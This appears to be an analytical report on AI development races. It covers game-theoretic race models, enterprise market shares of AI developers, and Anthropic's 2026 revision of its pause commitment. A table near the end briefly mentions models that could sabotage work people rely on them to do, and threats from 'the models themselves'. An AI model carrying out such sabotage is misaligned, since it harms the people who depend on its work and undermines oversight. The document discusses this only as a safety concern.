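Suppose two equally capable labs are in a race, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. A careful winner succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a hasty winner 70 per cent of the time, and either causes a disaster if it fails. Labs with the same policy have an even chance of winning, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. A success is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

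If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4. A lab that is hasty while its rival is careful can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.96. The other combinations work the same way:

| A lab's own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5.40 | 2.92 |
| Hasty | 5.96 | 4.20 |

Haste is the better reply in both columns, so both labs choose it. Each ends up with 4.2 instead of 5.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent, without any supporters leaving either lab. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

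A lab that fears disaster more than its rival does may still choose haste. If one lab counts a disaster as −20 instead of 0, it would be careful against a careful rival, expecting 3.4 from care and 0.76 from haste. But the rival is hasty whatever this lab does. Against a hasty rival, the safety-focused lab expects −2.28 from care and −1.8 from haste. The rival's haste has already raised the risk of disaster to 26 per cent. If the safety-focused lab is hasty too, the risk rises only to 30 per cent, while its own chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 per cent. It would stay careful only if it counted a disaster as worse than −32. Anthropic made a related collective-action argument in 2026, when it changed its commitment to pause.

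The result depends on how much haste improves a lab's chance of winning. With the original payoffs, if a hasty lab beat a careful one only 60 per cent of the time, each lab would do better to be careful whatever the other did. Between about 63 and 69 per cent, each lab does best by copying the other, so both may be careful or both hasty.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same conflict for any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

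A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers cutting it by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

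s = μ/(en),

as long as this is below 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The leader doesn't need to cut safety below that level, because the runner-up would no longer gain by cutting its own safety to compete. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

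The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to skipping precautions, so it lowers the risk in every row. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is then about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

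Information about rivals has a different effect in this race than in an election. A reliable poll gives a third candidate's supporters a reason to abandon that candidate. In this race, a leader who learns that a rival is close has a reason to be less careful, while a team far behind has no effect on how careful the winner is.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If the states' capabilities minus safety are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

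e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number m measures decisiveness, or how far a lead in performance settles the result. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety sharply, or that they are far apart and compete less. In one set of simulations, public information made the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, discovering a wide gap reduced the danger by more than discovering a close race increased it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when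 a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search through many ideas.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm that wrong beliefs can do. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American planners couldn't see the true numbers, so they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A voter who hears that her candidate is far behind may switch to another, but a competitor that hears it is far behind may speed up.

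### Two competitors against many

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

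In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained why firms race: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending heavily on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

The choice of policy depends on the number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few competitors, because firms use part of them for safety, but they add to the risk when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider mergers, credible commitments to slower development and a cautious public project. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will slow down, they may slow down too.

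*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less optimistic about one firm's restraint. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

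| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are results for an invented scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. Comparing the rows is more useful than relying on any single figure.

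If one of three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. In a roughly even race between n labs, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what a lab keeps without it. Any prize is enough with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times as much with three labs and more than 15 times as much with five. If the prize is below the threshold, rivals may speed up instead.

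Under Duverger's law, the electoral mechanism tends to produce two parties. Race models instead take the number of labs as given, and in them a race is usually least dangerous with only two. If supporters deserted the small labs until two developers were left, most of these models would imply less pressure on those two to cut safety. But the models mostly assume identical labs, and losing the most careful lab might cancel the benefit.

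### Disputes about whether labs must race

Even two competitors don't always race. In the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the incentive to race depends on the value of winning (W), the harm from disaster (D) and the chance that the winner loses control of its AI (q). If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so pausing is better when q is above W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Each side would still build if the other did, so above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so.

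*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. The reverse is true when the danger is high, and at intermediate levels either can happen, much as Palfrey's voters could settle on any of three pairs of candidates. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

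Choi and colleagues model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A strong first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early. But if firms can learn from a rival's release whether the technology is safe, and their own tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other go first, and both may wait too long.

Other researchers disagree about how much a shared catastrophe restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) responds to the general case for racing, arguing that its supporters may overrate the gains from winning and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. The disagreement is partly about whether holding back lowers the risk. If a rival will cause the disaster anyway, the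 size of the disaster gives a lab little reason to stop, as the safety-focused lab in the worked example found.

### Weak points of the race models

The weakest assumption in race models is probably the fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. But some safety work also makes a product more reliable, and customers may pay for that. If they do, a lab that cut this work would become less competitive. Other measures, such as promising to delay a model until it passes a test, clearly slow a lab down. Race models apply much better to these delays than to the reliability work.

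In Gan's results, when every lab must raise its safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent. Labs can do more safety work and race harder at the same time by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers.

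That response is possible partly because customers hardly matter in the model. Gan leaves revenue from services out of the labs' goals, and Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers, employees or investors. Race models can't show that desertion is unimportant, because they leave out the people who would desert.

Race models also offer little insight into labs with unusual aims. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is equally averse to disaster and equally hostile to its rivals, so all the teams lower their safety together and the leaders have no distinct practice for a small lab to adopt. They also count only the winner's precautions. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each side could leave part of the safety work to the other.

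Emery-Xu and colleagues use only four historical cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private information. These chosen examples make the reasoning easier to follow but cannot test it.

### Observations that would separate desertion from racing

For any real case, one can ask who chose between the labs, whether the labs were competing for a single prize, whether the safety-focused lab lost support because it looked unable to win, and whether it gave up a position. A single prize doesn't favor Duverger's account over the race models, or the reverse. Without one, supporters have no reason to desert, and in Gan's model three labs slow almost to the pace a common rule would set once speed no longer affects who gets the prize.

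The best evidence of desertion would be people saying that they left the small lab because it could not win, though they still preferred its policies. The lab would also lose more support after bad news about its prospects than after bad news about its product. In a race model, a lab could give up a policy even while its revenue, staff and funding were all growing.

The timing of a policy change is limited evidence of whether a lab was responding to its supporters or its rivals. A lab that changes its policy after losing supporters fits the desertion explanation better than one that changes first. But leaders can also act on losses they expect, as the Populists did in 1896, so an early change could be a response to either expected desertion or competition. The lab's stated reasons and internal documents would help distinguish the two.

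A lab's place in the field is more informative about which pressure it faces. Desertion should hurt labs that look too far behind to win. If labs can see each other's progress, racing should put the most pressure on those close to the lead. A front-runner that drops a safety policy is therefore unlikely to be a victim of desertion. When a lab far behind drops one, the case for blaming desertion rather than racing is weaker, because race models disagree about such labs. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a competitor with little capability holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, the firm behind races at full speed until it catches up, since only the leader's capability creates danger.

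Racing gives a lab a reason to drop rules that take time or computing power, such as pauses and long tests. It gives no direct reason to drop a rule that takes neither, such as a refusal to allow a certain use, unless the lost revenue would have paid for faster research. Supporters might desert the lab over either kind of rule if they thought it would keep the lab from winning.

Seeing what lets a lab return to its old position would also help show whether racing or desertion caused it to move. If racing was the cause, a rule that binds all the leading developers should be enough, even if the lab's reputation as a contender stays the same. If desertion was the cause, the lab needs to convince people that it can win, and supporters should then come back even if its rivals change nothing.

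## Business customers and the market shares of AI developers

If supporters desert small AI labs at all, this should be easiest to see among business customers, because they far outnumber funders and governments and several firms track what they buy. A Duverger-like process should leave two developers with nearly all the business, and buyers who like a smaller developer's product should leave because they doubt its future. Spending has recently become concentrated on two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is very little evidence that doubts about the others' future were a major cause.

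### Measures of who leads

The newest spending figures come from *2026* (2026), an annual report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. It estimates each developer's share of enterprise spending on model APIs, which let a company's own software use a developer's model. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers in September for the report.

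Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, instead counted paying businesses, using card and bill payments made through the finance company Ramp. In this count, a firm that spends $20 a month has the same weight as one that spends millions. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on a survey about the platforms that enterprises use to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

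OpenAI has a stronger position in two surveys from earlier in 2026. SaaStr (2026), a website for software companies, published results from about 500 respondents about which models their enterprises use and plan to keep. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI.

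| Source | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on model APIs | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Kharazian | Businesses that pay each developer | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
| Marshall | Main platform for agents | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |
| SaaStr | Enterprises that use a model and plan to continue | March 2026 | OpenAI 56%, Anthropic 48%, Google 40%, Grok 7% |
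| Wang and colleagues | Spending by very large companies | January 2026 | OpenAI about 56% |

Some of these rankings change too quickly to trust. In the survey that Marshall used, Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, and the sample changed each time. Even estimates of the share of businesses that use any AI depend heavily on the question. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compared Ramp's 55.9 per cent for September with a Census Bureau estimate of 19.8 per cent in the spring and a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. Ramp checks its own customers' accounts for AI payments, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample about AI use in the past two weeks, and many of McKinsey's respondents work at very large organisations.

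The ranking of the models themselves is also unstable, so a customer who wanted to back the eventual winner would have trouble identifying it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all had plausible claims to the world's best model over two or three years. In September 2026, one Ramp chart showed spending on OpenAI's Astra model overtaking spending on Anthropic's Fable.

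### Why two investors' surveys disagree

The fairest comparison with Andreessen Horowitz's survey is Menlo's previous one, which ended only two months earlier. From Menlo's survey, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues' figure for OpenAI is about twice as high.

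Much of the gap probably comes from which companies were in each sample. Wang and colleagues surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding startups. Menlo's estimates give weight to both startups' applications and large enterprises. Coding is Anthropic's strongest market, and Tully and colleagues put its share there at 54 per cent, against 21 per cent for OpenAI. They also based their market shares on API use in working products, while OpenAI does best in general chatbots, company knowledge search and customer support, some of which businesses buy as finished products.

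A survey could also easily rank the wrong developer first if it misses a few of the biggest buyers. Kharazian found that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue on Ramp, and that most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Menlo's 2026 survey has a similar imbalance. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, but the median enterprise only about 1.2 times as much.

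Both investors gain if the company they own looks like the leader. Wang and colleagues disclosed their interest and checked their results against outside data, including a panel of about 1,000 companies in which roughly 85 per cent used OpenAI and 55 per cent used Anthropic. That panel supports their figures on how many companies use each developer, but it doesn't show which developer receives more money. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining quickly.

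### The effective number of developers

The effective number of parties is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Two equal parties give an N of exactly 2, and a tiny third party hardly changes it. Menlo's 2025 shares for the three leaders were 40, 27 and 21 per cent. If the remaining 12 per cent is split into 8 and 4, the squared shares add up to 0.16 + 0.0729 + 0.0441 + 0.0064 + 0.0016 = 0.285, so N is about 3.5. The 2026 shares were 55, 31 and 9 per cent. If the remaining 5 per cent is treated as one firm, the sum is 0.4092 and N is about 2.4.

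| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 2.4 to 2.5 |

One end of each range assumes that a single firm holds the entire "others" share, and the other end assumes that many very small firms split it. In 2024, which falls between the first two rows, Anthropic had 24 per cent and OpenAI 34. The field may have become more or less concentrated between 2023 and 2025, but it clearly became more concentrated in the following year, when the two leaders' combined share rose from 67 to 86 per cent. That is close to the 90 per cent or more that the top two parties usually receive under plurality rule.

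An effective number near 2 doesn't guarantee two strong rivals. A market where one firm has 60 per cent and forty firms have 1 per cent each has an effective number of 2.7. The result also depends on what one counts. Marshall's respondents each named one main platform, as a voter names one candidate, and their answers give an effective number above 3.5 no matter how the platforms outside the top three split the remaining share.

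Google's fall from 21 to 9 per cent looks most like the fate of a third candidate, but it is a poor example of desertion because a company with annual revenue above $400 billion is in no danger of disappearing. Menlo's explanation is that spending follows capability. Google may not have lost revenue either. Enterprise spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in a year, and if API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled while its share fell by over half. In Menlo's survey, 55 per cent of the additional AI spending came from new budgets. In elections, by contrast, turnout rarely changes much and one party's gain is mostly another's loss.

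Another pattern resembles the mechanical effect, in which the counting rule gives small parties a smaller share of seats than of votes, but its cause is lower prices. Models with openly available weights, which anyone can download and run, account for 19 per cent of American enterprises' usage but only 4 per cent of their spending on models. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 per cent of usage should correspond to about 4.2 per cent of spending, so the price difference explains the whole gap.

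Buyers are also still trying new suppliers. Chinese models had about 1 per cent of enterprise API usage in late 2025, and American companies were wary of them. A year later they took 89 per cent of enterprise spending on open models, with 61 per cent going to Kimi alone, and had replaced Meta's Llama as the usual choice. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, grew its share of Ramp's businesses from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also argues that cheap and specialised models will threaten the two leaders' revenue growth.

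### What a customer gets from a small supplier

A vote for a candidate with no chance of winning doesn't affect the result, but a company that buys a small lab's model can use it whatever other buyers choose. If the model sorts insurance claims well, it does so whether the lab has 2 per cent of the market or 50.

Companies can also use more than one developer's models at once, and most appear to. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay Anthropic and the share that pay OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent pay for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must pay both. That is about half of the businesses that pay for AI. Among the large companies in Wang and colleagues' study, 81 per cent were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier.

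Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described companies as regularly changing supplier when new models come out. But when Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025, only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Multihoming helps to reconcile these two accounts of customer loyalty, because a company that already pays several developers can send more of its work to one of them without leaving the others, and a company that is spending more can give the increase to a newcomer.

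A buyer may still avoid a small lab for fear that it will close. Suppose a small lab's model is worth $1 million a year to a company and the leader's is worth $900,000. If the small lab fails, the company has to rebuild its systems around another model. It should choose the small lab as long as the yearly chance of failure times the cost of rebuilding is less than the $100,000 difference in value. If rebuilding costs $400,000, the company can accept a yearly risk of up to 25 per cent, but if it costs $2 million, the limit is 5 per cent. Fear of failure therefore matters much more to companies that have built many of their systems around one supplier.

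That fear can also help cause the failure, because the lab needs revenue to survive and each customer has to guess whether the others will stay. This is the most plausible reason for customers to desert a lab, but the surveys show little sign of it so far. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of enterprises preferred established software companies when they had the option, but they cited trust, integration with existing systems and easier purchasing. One of Menlo's respondents started with Llama and DeepSeek, then moved entirely to closed models because they performed better.

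### When markets tip to one supplier

Economists say that a market tips when nearly all its users end up on one platform. Many models of tipping, like Palfrey's model of elections, allow several outcomes without predicting which will occur. *When Do Markets Tip?* gets a single prediction by assuming that people think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do. If users can join just one platform and agree on which is better, the market tips to that platform. If they can join several, one platform may attract everyone while another survives as a backup for some. If different users prefer different platforms, the market stays divided.

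Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes experiments by Dylan Minor, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which groups of four or eight people repeatedly chose between two platforms. Nearly all the groups ended up on one platform, even when the two were identical. Both platforms survived only when each suited a different type of player well enough to outweigh the better platform's general advantages.

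These players had to pick one platform in each round, whereas a company can buy two models and gains little when other companies use the same one. Developers also have different strengths. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and OpenAI in general chatbots. Under these conditions, the theory predicts either one leading developer with others as backups or a divided market, and both would leave some room for a small lab.

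These conditions could change if agents tie companies more closely to one developer. Agents need a layer of software to control what each one may do, and moving that layer is harder than sending a question to a different model. Wang and colleagues reported that switching costs were rising. In Marshall's survey, 26 per cent of enterprises expected a model developer's own service to be their main control layer by the end of 2026, while 33 per cent expected to combine the developer's tools with outside ones. When asked what worried them about leaving control to a developer, 28 per cent chose inflexibility across models and tools and 16 per cent chose lock-in.

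Software companies can also choose a model for their customers through partnerships. The investor Tunguz described how Salesforce made Claude the default model in its sales software and in Slack, so customers who wanted another had to negotiate for it. A small lab left out of such deals could lose business from people who never compared it with its rivals. A few large software companies then make the decision, and they can assess a lab's prospects directly without having to guess what thousands of other buyers believe.

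Companies can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the supplier's size. In November 2026, OpenAI cut off the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought it. OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation on the same day. That summer, an American export order had made Anthropic's Fable unavailable outside the United States for three weeks. Such episodes give companies a reason to keep a second supplier, possibly a small one, even when they expect their main supplier to stay ahead.

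### Training costs and the natural monopoly debate

The cost of training could reduce the number of developers even if buyers paid no attention to who was likely to win. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. For two firms, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to the total output Q. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They also expect users' data to give the leading developers an advantage, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

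Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. Their example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. They also stress that other developers can follow the leaders cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made it possible. They think user data now matters little, because developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

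The argument about followers is stronger than the one about costs. Menlo estimated that in 2026 the industry was spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models, while enterprises spent $176.8 billion on using AI. Development spending was thus about 58 per cent of enterprise spending, a far higher share than in Goldstein and Salib's example, which covers one training run and leaves out most research. A company must keep paying these costs to stay at the frontier. Followers can survive without paying them, but may earn very little, judging by the 4 per cent of spending that goes to open models.

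A safety-focused lab could find it hard to accept staying six months behind the leading developers. It might survive as a business but lose the influence over leading models that was its reason for building them. If costs pushed it out of the frontier, however, the process would differ from the one Duverger described. Customers would not need to share a belief about which developer would win, and persuading them that the lab had a future would not pay for its next model.

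### Whether buyers choose on safety

Customers can push a lab away from a strict safety policy, or reward it for keeping one, only if the policy affects what they buy. The most encouraging evidence is a Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), in which 46 per cent of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, compared with 44 per cent for price and 42 per cent for performance. Since the answer combined security with safety, it could cover anything from leaked customer records to offensive replies. It doesn't show that anyone chose a developer for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

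Other surveys also point to buyers' concerns about their own businesses. Wang and colleagues found that data security was one reason large companies preferred closed models. Anthropic drew criticism when it told users of Fable that it would keep their data for 30 days, and Kitson reported that Kharazian blamed the model's slow start on its price and its data storage requirements. The storage rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales. But these customers disliked the terms, and more of Ramp's businesses were still paying Anthropic than OpenAI in October.

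Demand for protection against severe risks is also likely to be weak. A bank that buys from a careless developer bears only a tiny part of any added danger to the world, and its contract is unlikely to change the developer's policy. But the bank bears all the losses from using a worse model. A government has more reason to care about the wider danger and more power to bargain over it, but most customers are in the bank's position.

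Anthropic's rise from 12 to 55 per cent of API spending shows that a safety-focused lab can win customers, but its safety policies may not be the reason, because programmers also preferred its models over the same period. An experiment could separate these motives by offering buyers two suppliers with the same product and price, and varying only one supplier's safety policy or its chance of surviving. Buyers would be deserting a stricter supplier, in Duverger's sense, if they turned it down only when its survival was in doubt.

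A strict safety policy can lose a lab customers who don't know the policy exists. The leading models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, took 69.5 per cent of AI spending on Ramp in October, and buyers switch to new models quickly. Within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, 45 per cent of Anthropic's customers were using its Sonnet version, while the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83 to 16 per cent. A lab that held back a finished model for several months of tests could lose a lot of business to a rival's newer model, even if every customer expected the lab to survive and approved of the delay.

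## Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's own rules once required it to accept that kind of delay. In September 2023 it published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because it feared that competitors would keep going if it stopped. This looks like the clearest case of conformity by a safety-focused lab, although Anthropic was gaining customers quickly at the time and its promise had always contained an exception for reckless competitors.

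### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what much stronger models would need.

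When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped that the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time and that other developers would copy it. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had expected the highest levels to be difficult or impossible to reach alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

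Anthropic's promise to pause was explicit, though people on both sides of the later argument often call it "implied". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the first version of the policy, in which the company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, hold back new ones, or both, if it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

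The exception to Anthropic's pause commitment changed more than the commitment itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, compares the two wordings. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a situation where a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help prevent that catastrophe.

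Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

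An emergency of the first kind might never happen, but any field with several developers is likely to include a competitor with weaker safeguards. So from October 2024, Anthropic's duty to pause depended heavily on what its competitors did. Many readers missed this, perhaps because the clause was in a footnote and the summary left it out.

Anthropic also adjusted its safeguards. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3 protections and decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called the latter decision a minor revision in its log of updates.

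### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

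| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams to make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of similar strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
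| Could sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | A strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work, test models systematically and publish the findings | A strong argument that covers users backed by major states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

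RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security measures by the attackers they can stop. Measures at its fourth level should prevent state-level adversaries from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic had presented some of the recommendations in the right-hand column as its own commitments in the old policy, but wrote in version 3.0 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

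Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if others didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain in the Risk Report how its competitors affected the decision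 and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve that report. The new policy provides a regular procedure for a decision that the old one treated as an exception.

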